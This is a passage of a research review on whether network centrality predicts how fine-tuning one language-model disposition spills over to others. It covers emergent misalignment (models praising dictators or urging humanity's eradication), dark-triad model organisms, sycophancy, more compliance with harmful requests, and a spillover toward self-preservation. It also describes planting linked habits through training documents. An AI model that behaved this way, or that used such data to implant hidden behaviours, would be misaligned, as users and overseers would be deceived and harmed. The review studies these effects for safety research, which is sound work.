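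The ceiling also doesn't account for noise in the training runs. *May research note* (2026), an earlier write-up of the project, estimated this noise for a smaller matrix of nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. Repeating the experiment with a different split of the data gave a correlation of about 0.8 with the original matrix, and training another model gave about 0.63. Persona vectors reached 0.32, so they captured a fair share of what was predictable.

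A correlation of 0.45 across cells does not mean that similarity can identify the value with the highest out-influence. Similarity could predict which values each training run changes most without predicting which run causes the most change overall. A value's average similarity to all the others would be a kind of strength centrality, computed from activations instead of test scores, but Liu and colleagues did not test it against the row averages.

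The researchers averaged similarities within sets of values. They trained 64 copies of a model on six values each, then inserted an answer that violated the training into the conversation and checked whether the model went along with it. Models trained on more similar values tended to resist the violation better (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity may therefore help developers choose values that work well together, which is a different problem from finding the one value that changes the rest.

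### Warmth, empathy and other side effects

Training a desirable disposition can make others worse. The best-known example is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. They fine-tuned several open models and a version of GPT-4 on answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models were more sycophantic and made more errors on general-knowledge and medical questions. Even if warmth were highly central among the dispositions of existing models, that would not be enough reason to train more of it.

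In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects across 15 values, including empathy, honesty, creativity and, for comparison, deception and violence. They sorted existing preference data by the values each answer expressed and used it to train eight models from three families. Among the resulting links, models trained on creativity unsurprisingly often expressed innovation, and models trained on justice often expressed fairness. Such pairs resemble the near-duplicate questionnaire items that inflate a symptom's strength, and provide little evidence about influence between separate dispositions.

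Training on empathy, honesty or respect for the law made models refuse more harmful requests, while training on deception or violence made them refuse fewer. Training on creativity lowered refusals even more. After training on any of the 15 values, including violence, models used more empathetic language and validated users more.

An effect that appears in every row cannot help a developer choose between the rows, and it may have little to do with the values themselves. Arora and colleagues compared each trained model with the original, so the change could come simply from fine-tuning on this kind of preference data. A control model trained on a random sample of the same data would help separate the two explanations.

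Much of the effect may come from prompting rather than training. For the tests of refusals and validating language, Arora and colleagues also instructed the models to express the target value. OLMo-2 Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, expressed that value in 2.7% of answers at first, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the instruction alone, and 56.4% with both. For models like this one, the study measures the side effects of prompting more than spillover from training.

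The amount of training data also varied, from 637 pairs of answers for violence to 66,509 for empathy. If empathy had the widest effects, a developer could not tell whether this was due to empathy itself or to about a hundred times as many examples. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using the same number of examples for every value.

Even with equal amounts of data, training may work better for some values than for others. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) proposes correcting for this by dividing the average change in each untrained value by the change in the target value. If steering a model towards security raises its security score by 0.20 and lowers its stimulation score by 0.05, the corrected spillover is −0.25. The correction makes weak and strong interventions comparable, but the result becomes unstable when the target score barely changes.

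The "tax" in their title is a different quantity. For every scenario, Chen and Shen record how much each of ten values changed after the intervention, then correlate these changes across scenarios. With R<sub>uw</sub> as the correlation between the changes in values u and w, the tax on value u is

$$\mathrm{VAT}(u)=\sqrt{\sum_w R_{uw}^2}$$

This is closer to strength centrality than to out-influence. A value scores high if it changes along with many others, whether it causes their changes, results from them, or shares a cause with them. A prompt that made the model give more extreme ratings in some scenarios than in others could raise the tax on every value.

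Steering four models with example prompts produced changes in the target ranging from −0.18 to 0.83, but the score for the whole system stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. Under the paper's formula, these scores correspond to correlations of only about 0.03 to 0.05 between the changes in two values, excluding each value's correlation with itself. The values therefore changed almost independently from one scenario to the next. Spillover is still possible, because an intervention could shift each of two values by a constant amount across scenarios without producing any correlation between the changes.

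### Spillover depends on the examples

Developers can also design training to reduce spillover. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on survey questions about ten basic human values. For each value in turn, they trained the model to give that value the lowest rating and to repeat its original ratings on questions about the other nine. On new questions, ratings of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on a six-point scale, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points.

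The typical spillover was therefore between 7% and 23% of the change in the target. It was about 55% in Liu and colleagues' smaller Qwen model, which was trained without such examples to keep the other values stable. The comparison is rough because Nie and colleagues measured survey answers and Liu and colleagues measured choices in conflicts. Still, it suggests that a low out-influence may reflect the other training data as well as the disposition itself.

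The wording of the training statements also affects the results. Nie and colleagues tested whether the lower ratings carried over to moral judgements about everyday disputes from Reddit. For universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature) in Qwen3 8B, the judgements shifted by 14.55% in the expected direction. When the researchers rewrote the survey statements about the same value to stress restraint and rules over action, the judgements shifted by 11.76% in the opposite direction. A ranking of dispositions by out-influence would therefore need several training sets per disposition, to check that it reflects differences between the dispositions rather than between the training sets.

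### Dark traits in people and in language models

One study contains both a centrality ranking and training experiments on some of the same traits. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first measured three antisocial traits in people and then trained them into language models. The traits were Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain), narcissism and psychopathy.

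In the human part, 318 adults completed a questionnaire on the three traits and another on three aspects of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to recognise what others feel. Affective resonance is sympathy for them. Affective dissonance is an inappropriate reaction, such as pleasure at someone's pain, but the questionnaire scores it in reverse, so a low score means less empathy. Lulla and colleagues estimated a network of the six scores with the EBICglasso and calculated strength:

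| Node | Strength |
|---|---|
| Affective resonance | 1.21 |
| Psychopathy | 1.07 |
| Affective dissonance | 1.00 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.66 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 |

The paper gives no figure for narcissism but describes it as ranking between affective dissonance and Machiavellianism. The top of the ranking is uncertain because the 95% intervals for affective resonance (1.05 to 1.53) and psychopathy (0.95 to 1.29) overlap considerably.

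Lulla and colleagues are also inconsistent about which node is most central. In their network results, they rank affective resonance first, and affective dissonance is third by the strengths they report. But they later call affective dissonance the most central node, and in the discussion they describe it as the central empathic deficit and say that this replicates earlier network analyses.

Adding more variables changed the top node again. A second network, based on the 277 people with complete data, had 19 variables, including scores from games of risk and deception. The most central node was now the adjusted number of pumps in a game where players earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. Its strength was 1.10. The plain average number of pumps, which is almost the same measurement, had a strength of 0.94. As with near-duplicate questionnaire items, the edge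 between the two scores probably accounts for much of their strength. Choosing a treatment target from this ranking would mean trying to change how people play the balloon game. The network also had fewer than two people per possible edge.

For the second part, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama. The training examples were items from established personality questionnaires, paired with the most extreme answer, such as strongly disagreeing that honesty is always the best policy. They trained separate copies on each trait. They then tested the copies with moral dilemmas, choices about whether to lie, and the questionnaires from the human study, which shared no dark-trait items with the training data. The table gives averages across the seven models. The first five rows use a scale from 1 to 5.

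| Measure | Before training | Trained on Machiavellianism | Trained on narcissism | Trained on psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Affective dissonance (low = less empathy) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Approves of clearly unjustified harm | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
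| Self-serving lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

Training on one trait sometimes changed other traits more than the intended one. Training on narcissism raised narcissism by 1.04 points, but it raised Machiavellianism by 1.08 and psychopathy by 1.20.

We can use these averages to calculate a limited version of out-influence that counts only effects on the other two dark traits. Training on Machiavellianism raised narcissism by 0.95 and psychopathy by 1.70, an average of 1.33. The same calculation gives 1.14 for narcissism and 1.01 for psychopathy. This order is the reverse of the one in the human network, where psychopathy was the most central of the three and Machiavellianism the least. Machiavellian training also had the largest effect on affective dissonance, which fell by 2.25 points, and on approval of unjustified harm.

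The reversal is suggestive at best. Three traits have only six possible orders, so chance would produce an exact reversal one time in six. The differences in out-influence are also small compared with the spread between models and repeated runs, which had standard deviations of about 0.6 to 1.3 on these traits. The order also depends on the measure. Narcissistic training increased lying the most, and Machiavellian training the least. If we apply Chen and Shen's correction and divide each average spillover by the change in the trained trait, narcissism comes first at 1.10, followed by Machiavellianism at 0.89, with psychopathy still last at 0.71.

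The training set for Machiavellianism had 36 items, compared with 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy (44 for the OpenAI models, because 20 items broke the company's usage rules). Training on Machiavellianism had the widest effects on the other traits despite using the fewest items, so the number of items can't explain the result. Their content might explain it, since many of the Machiavellianism items are general statements about honesty, trust and human nature, while many of the psychopathy items concern specific acts such as shoplifting or carrying a weapon.

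The large fall in affective dissonance shows that it responds when other traits are trained, which is a property of its column in the spillover matrix. Lulla and colleagues say the fall mirrors the node's central place in the human network, but to measure its out-influence, they would have had to train affective dissonance and see whether the dark traits changed. They trained none of the three aspects of empathy, so they tested neither the node at the top of their ranking nor the one they treat as central in their discussion. Affective dissonance also had more room to fall than most traits because its score started at 4.64 out of 5.

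Even a complete experiment of this kind would compare the centrality of traits in people with the effects of training in models. But a developer would want to know whether centrality computed across language models predicts the effects of training the same dispositions, and nobody appears to have published that comparison. Liu and colleagues report training results for 49 values but did not estimate a network from the scores of many existing models. Petrova and Burden have scores for 24 existing models but ran no training experiments.

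## Why training on one behaviour changes others

A spillover matrix shows that training a model on one disposition changed another, but not how. The two behaviours may be linked because the model has learned that whoever does the first also does the second, so strengthening the first brings out the second. Or they may share a common cause inside the model. Language models learn from text by many kinds of writers, and they may represent what sort of character is speaking in a way that affects every answer. Training on one behaviour would then shift that character, which would change the model's other behaviours.

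If direct links between behaviours are responsible, training on one behaviour may change only one other, and training on the second need not change the first. If a shared representation of character is responsible, training on any behaviour that expresses it should shift all the others in similar proportions. Fine-tuning would then resemble the therapies that change several symptoms at once.

### Emergent misalignment

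In the first well-known case, in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued that humanity should be eradicated. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a set of 48.

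When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. This favours the character explanation, because someone who hides flaws in a program is probably malicious, while a teacher who writes the same program as an example isn't. If insecure code were directly linked to praise for dictators, the framing should matter much less.

However, the contrast does not always replicate. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets and found that it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice seems to produce the effect more reliably,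 so most later studies use that instead.

### A shared representation of character

To look for a common cause inside the model, researchers often use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. These are the same differences in average activations that helped to predict spillover between values. A model computes in successive layers, each with its own vector, and Liu and colleagues kept the one that changed the model's behaviour most when they added it to the activations. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model expressed that trait. Even training on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined towards evil.

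Such correlations could again be misleading, but here researchers can intervene on the suspected cause. Nadaf had a model read the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. These differences gave similar sets of directions across four unrelated topics.

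Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on four models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening a single internal feature, and also brought misaligned models back to near-normal rates.

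This is better evidence for a common cause than any correlation between behaviours. But Nadaf's removal of the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and that alone may have prevented the spread to other behaviours. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, which suggests that the misalignment also has other causes or that the later removal was less effective.

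In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes a hidden variable, character, which then controls behaviour across tasks. They trained two models on answers written in the voice of an evil assistant. These models became much more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice, which scored near zero. This comparison is not decisive, because the evil answers already contained the malice that the misalignment score measures. The models' general knowledge hardly changed, however, so it is unlikely that training merely damaged them.

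The closest match to a factor model comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), which trained models on one level of a belief system and measured five others. A single pattern of changes, scaled by one loading per level, fitted the results as well as a separate pattern for each level did. The loadings ranged only from 0.83 to 1.09, so ranking these levels would have shown little difference between them.

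One hidden variable can't explain all of these changes, though. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). If a single variable had produced all eight in fixed proportions, models with the same overall misalignment should have had similar scores on each behaviour. Yet among 1,317 pairs with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Some of these differences may exist because the same change of character produces different behaviour in different models.

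### Do separately trained models share components?

Models trained on different kinds of bad advice may become misaligned through some of the same internal parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies.

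Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Random replacements had a smaller effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable, since transplanting them from one copy to another recovered on average between 59% and 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. These results come from only nine prompts. They also come from a single starting model, so the copies may share heads mainly because they began as the same network.

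A shared component is also limited evidence that training one behaviour will change another. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) located attention heads associated with honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness in six models. Many heads served more than one value, and suppressing the heads for one value also impaired the others. But in most heads that served both honesty and harmlessness, the directions for the two values were nearly perpendicular. Suppressing such a head affects both values, but training could in principle change one without changing the other.

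### Linking two behaviours through documents

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked behaviours. They wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news stories and extracts from novels, about a fictitious character with two unrelated habits, and mixed them with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends. After training on these documents, the models did not discourage friendships in any of 100 test answers.

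The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first habit. The rate of the second habit rose too, from 0% to between 23% and 93% across three characters and two models. Models that had not been trained on the documents learned only the first habit. Training on a similar but different habit, such as explaining science like a classroom teacher, brought out the second habit at most 10% of the time, so the link was fairly specific.

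Two behaviours could also become linked through a third. The researchers added documents about another character who shared Ducky's hostility to friendships and recommended whisky as a present for classmates. No document described both the rubber-duck style and the whisky recommendation, but training on the style now produced both the hostility and the whisky recommendation. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B.

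| Character | First habit | Second habit | Second habit when a prompt asks for the first | First habit after training on the second | Third habit after training on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wants to subjugate humanity | 47% | 97% | 71% |
| Ducky | Explains like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 45% | 0% | 64% |

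A correlation network computed before the second round of training could not contain these links. The correlation between behaviours A and B is

$$r_{AB}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\sigma_A\,\sigma_B}$$

If no model ever shows behaviour B, its correlation with any other behaviour is undefined, because B's standard deviation and the covariance are both zero. Better tests or more models wouldn't help. A model whose training data included text about Ducky and one whose data didn't both score zero for discouraging friendships, but training them on the rubber-duck style has very different effects. No index calculated from those scores, including centrality, can distinguish the two models.

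Varying the prompts could partly solve this problem. A prompt that asked for the first habit often brought out the second, so a network estimated from data with a different prompt in each row could reveal the link. But the researcher would have to include a prompt that elicits the first habit, which already amounts to a small intervention.

The experiment has features of both explanations. The documents described characters, and training on one habit may have led the model to take on the whole character. But Ducky's link ran only one way, which would not be expected from a shared character. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the answers discouraging friendships, written in an ordinary voice, may have trained the model away from the rubber-duck style. They also tried activating the first habit with its persona vector after removing any overlap with the second habit's vector. The second habit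 still appeared in as many as 60% to 80% of answers, so the link was not simply due to both habits having the same direction.

It is unclear how often ordinary training data create links this strong. The instructions for the Acaciawl documents stated that anyone who doesn't prefer owls has no favourite tree, and few real texts connect two habits so explicitly.

### One disposition across many topics

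Spillover from one disposition to another should be easier to predict if a single disposition spreads in a regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how unsafe advice and sycophancy spread from the topic of training to other topics. They fine-tuned five models under many settings and recorded the share of bad answers on the trained topic, p<sub>in</sub>, and on an untrained one, p<sub>out</sub>. The two rates followed a probit-linear relation:

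$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The probit function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β is how much the untrained topic changes as the trained one does. For each of 14 pairs of topics, one line fitted all five models closely (R<sup>2</sup> of at least 0.9). When a model was left out of the fit, the line predicted its results well for sycophancy (median R<sup>2</sup> of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

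Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large updates mostly affected how much a behaviour spread by changing how much the model learned it. Changing which layers the training could update altered how much the behaviour spread for a given amount of learning. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself questions, the slope of spread against learning was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could.

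Suppose the intercept α is −0.5 in both cases. If the model gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, the predicted rate of unsafe answers to do-it-yourself questions is 62% with the steeper slope and 49% with the shallower one. If it gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, both lines predict 31%, so the choice of layers matters only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

Sycophancy, by contrast, was nearly as common on untrained topics as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers updated. Flattering a user about a legal question may be much the same behaviour as flattering them about money, while dangerous medical advice and dangerous wiring advice require different knowledge.

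These results concern one disposition across different topics, so they do not establish that the effect of honesty on sycophancy would also follow a line. They show that the effects of training on the same examples can spread more or less widely depending on which parts of the model change.

### Influence depends on the model's history and the method

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared four ways of strengthening a disposition, across 24 dispositions and three models: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and earns a reward when they show the disposition. They then checked what best predicted the spillovers from supervised fine-tuning.

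| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the same disposition in the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same disposition | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other dispositions | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same disposition | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

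Another model trained in the same way predicted a model's spillovers better than the same model trained by reinforcement learning. Some of this gap must come from the examples, since a different model wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so noise lowers all of these correlations. The training method also affected how symmetric the spillovers were. The effect of training behaviour A on behaviour B correlated with the reverse effect at 0.56 for reinforcement learning and 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. An undirected edge would therefore lose less information about spillovers from reinforcement learning than about those from supervised fine-tuning.

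The third row of the table shows that much of the change after training did not depend on which disposition the researchers trained. Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more, show less care for users and refuse fewer harmful requests. These shifts correlated 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version, which had no assistant training yet. Fine-tuning seems to have undone part of that training, so a ranking of dispositions by influence will partly reflect how easily the other dispositions change.

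Earlier training matters in other ways. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 13 datasets, but the average shift towards misbehaviour ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's low figure may partly reflect a fine-tuning method that reached fewer of its components. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites a study in which adding texts about well-behaved AI during initial training cut misalignment from 45% to 9%. In the paper's own experiments, later training in helpfulness weakened a model's compassion for animals, while training in coding preserved it.

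The format of the examples can also determine whether training changes other behaviours. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

A disposition's out-influence therefore depends on the starting model, the examples and the training method, and could change if a developer altered any of them. A centrality score gives each disposition one number, which cannot be right for every combination of these. This problem is more serious than sampling error because collecting more test scores would not fix it, only estimate the same number more precisely.

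### What stays the same

Some of the structure inside models is much more stable. Liu and colleagues measured how similar the persona vectors for 66 values were to one another in each combination of four base models and two training methods. The eight resulting tables correlated with one another at 0.84 on average and never below 0.75. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement for 21 emotions in five small models, but warns that this might reflect how English describes emotions more than anything about the models.

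Training can also change a model's behaviour while leaving its internal directions, such as the one for honesty, largely intact. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty vector taken from the model before this training cut misaligned answers to between 20.8% and 24.2% and raised the honesty score to at least 74.6%.

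The main direction in which fine-tuning changes models also looks fairly stable across datasets. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked four models along seven trait directions during fine-tuning. One axis, towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how the models moved, and it barely changed when the researchers left out any one dataset. In two of the models, however, training on harmless maths moved activations in the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice, but less far.

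Two values can keep the same relationship inside a model even though one kind of training changes both and another changes only one. Liu and colleagues' similarity tables agreed closely across models and training methods, but even their best measure of similarity had a correlation of only 0.45 with the spillover between values.

Hunter and colleagues found something similar when they ran a factor analysis on the trained and prompted versions of each model. The same three factors appeared in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation. But the largest spillover from a seemingly harmless disposition to a worrying one was from claiming sentience to self-preservation, which barely loaded on any factor. Shared factors may therefore explain the broad pattern but not the link a developer most needs to know about.

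The most encouraging result for centrality comes from *Steering Geometry* (2026), which steered models towards each of 20 human values by changing their activations and measured the effect on the other 19. Steering towards some values had strong effects whichever other value the researchers measured. If the same is true of fine-tuning with a fixed method and fixed kinds of examples, dispositions would have a consistent ranking by how widely training them affects the rest, which centrality might predict.

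## A test of centrality for choosing which dispositions to train

The following proposal would test whether centrality predicts which dispositions change the others most when a developer trains them:

1. Fix the population of checkpoints and the list of dispositions.
2. Score every checkpoint on its conduct and, separately, on its self-descriptions.
3. Estimate the network, rank the dispositions by centrality and register the ranking publicly.
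4. Train copies of one model on central, peripheral and randomly chosen dispositions until every target has changed by the same amount.
5. Repeat with several random seeds and at least two training methods.
6. Measure out-influence on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.
7. Compare centrality's predictions with those of cheaper measures.

### Scoring the checkpoints

Estimating the network requires far more checkpoints than dispositions, so the few dozen well-known public models are not enough. A large developer may have hundreds of checkpoints left over from earlier training runs with different data and seeds. It should use only a few from each run, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical.

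Before any training, the developer runs a check that takes little compute. They split the runs in half at random, estimate a network from each half and compare the two centrality rankings. If the rankings disagree, as they largely did in the grief study described earlier, the test can stop there.

Models' self-descriptions are easier to collect than samples of their behaviour, but Kocielnik and colleagues argue that researchers must first establish when self-descriptions predict behaviour. AI judges alone can't establish this. For a trait that Contreras calls responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same samples. The evidence that these correlations differ is modest (p = 0.04, from 25 models), but it is a good reason to have people rate some answers from every test.

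The tests also shouldn't overlap, or near duplicates will look central. Hunter and colleagues scored the sample answers for each trait on every other trait's test, then replaced questions that affected more than one unintended trait.

The registered plan should name one centrality index, because anyone who tries many will probably find one that fits the results. If a high score is desirable for every disposition, expected influence is the natural predictor of out-influence, since both take account of positive and negative signs. Strength ignores signs, so it should predict the average size of the spillovers regardless of their direction.

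### Changing every target by the same amount

In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the average change in untrained traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the trained one, and it tended to be larger when the trained trait changed more (a correlation of 0.45). A disposition could therefore seem influential only because its training worked well. To prevent this, the developer can save copies throughout each run and use the first one in which the target has risen by a fixed amount, such as half a standard deviation of the checkpoints' scores.

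That amount should be small enough that every target reaches it while its score is still rising steadily. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. In the runs that led to misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Two copies could therefore have almost the same target score but very different spillovers, because one had trained for longer.

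Some targets will not reach the fixed amount. In 24 of Hunter and colleagues' 240 runs, the target hardly changed or changed in the wrong direction. Supervised fine-tuning failed to make either of two assistant models more agreeable or more caring towards users, perhaps because they already scored high. The developer should report such failures, since a central disposition that training cannot raise is a poor target.

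The design also needs a control group trained on neutral examples. In Qwen3.5-9B, neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The same model should write the examples for all the dispositions, because a model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training examples. When Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on neutral answers written by Qwen3-8B, the changes in the Llama model's traits correlated 0.90 with the original differences between the two models.

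The developer should use more than one seed per disposition, because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. The developer should also analyse each training method separately, because a ranking that works for supervised fine-tuning may fail for reinforcement learning.

### How many dispositions to train

Each disposition supplies one data point: its centrality and its out-influence. More seeds make the out-influence more precise but don't add data points. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of dispositions is approximately

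$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 trained dispositions. Liu and colleagues trained 49 by both of their methods, and with that many the smallest detectable correlation is about 0.39. With Hunter and colleagues' 24, it is about 0.55.

Here r is the correlation between the measured values, and noise lowers this correlation. If centrality and out-influence each have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 is measured as 0.4, and detecting it takes about 47 dispositions, so 49 is a sensible target. With three seeds and two methods, 49 dispositions require 294 training runs plus the neutral ones.

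A developer without the resources to do this could draw at least 29 dispositions at random from the full list, then add the few most central and least central ones. The correlation should use only the random draw, because adding extreme cases would inflate it. The extra dispositions show what a developer would gain by following the ranking.

Even a successful ranking would often miss the best target. If centrality and out-influence are roughly normally distributed and correlate at 0.5, the most central of 49 dispositions will have an out-influence about 1.1 standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.2 for the disposition with the highest out-influence.

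### Cheaper ways to make the ranking

Centrality should also predict better than simpler measures that need no network:

- the disposition's average score across the checkpoints
- the variance of its scores
- its loading on the general factor
- the average similarity between its persona vector and those of the other dispositions

The loading will be especially hard to outperform if one factor dominates, as in Petrova and Burden's data, where no component after the first explained more variance than random data would produce.

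Suppose that centrality correlates 0.50 with out-influence, the loading correlates 0.45 with out-influence, and the two predictors correlate 0.97 with each other, as strength and loadings did in Hallquist and colleagues' simulations. With the loading held constant, centrality's correlation with out-influence falls to 0.29. Detecting a correlation of that size would take about 91 dispositions. A test with 49 could show that centrality predicts out-influence, but probably not that it adds anything to the loading. If centrality adds nothing detectable, the developer should use the loading, which is easier to estimate.

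Prompting is another strong alternative to centrality. A developer can instruct a model to show each disposition in turn and measure the others, without training anything. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the effects of these prompts correlated at 0.58 with the spillovers from fine-tuning. Centrality could easily require more testing, since a network based on 500 checkpoints takes 500 rounds, while prompting for 49 dispositions takes 49.

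Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the spillovers from the tests' definitions, without any experiment. Its forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the actual spillovers, which was worse than prompting. Both figures are for individual spillovers, so the proposed test would have to average each method's predictions by disposition before comparing them with centrality.

### Whether a ranking carries over to new models

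A developer who has trained all 49 dispositions already knows which had the most influence in that model and no longer needs centrality to predict this. Using centrality saves money only if a ranking that works on small or older models also works on new ones.

Results from small models may carry over to larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on the same range of datasets. The datasets that gave the small models lower errors on a task generally did the same for the large ones, even though the small models used 175 times less computation. However, the study measured prediction errors, and findings about dispositions may not carry over as well.

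Schreiber and Goldstein's results are less encouraging. Of the open models they tested, only the two assistant models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. A developer who had tested only small models might have concluded that training on insecure code has little influence on other behaviour.

Even models of the same size can differ by chance. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on facts about the positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the models' random starting values and the order of their data. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using cities either all in the Americas or all outside them.

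On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models' errors at the end of initial training had been within 5% of one another. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less. The task was artificial and involved only one skill, so the result is weak evidence about dispositions, but it is a reason to test a ranking on more than one separately trained model.

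The first validation can take little compute if it uses a small model. If a run on a small model takes 1% of the compute of a run on a large one, 294 small runs take about as much as three large ones. But the developer would still have to confirm the ranking on a large model at least once, which takes another 29 or so dispositions if the expected correlation is 0.5. The developer would start to save compute only with the model after that.

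By then the developer would also have the old model's spillovers, which for many purposes would be a better predictor than centrality. In Hunter and colleagues' comparison, no predictor of a model's spillovers from fine-tuning did better than the spillovers of other models. Centrality would be most useful for a disposition that nobody has trained yet. The developer could write a test for that disposition, score the stored checkpoints on it and see where the disposition ranks in centrality.

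### Wide influence can be harmful

A disposition that changes many others may change them for the worse. When Hunter and colleagues trained models to be more cooperative, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84 on their standardised scale and punitiveness rose by 0.62. Cooperation might therefore be a poor disposition to train, even if a high centrality ranking correctly reflected its influence.

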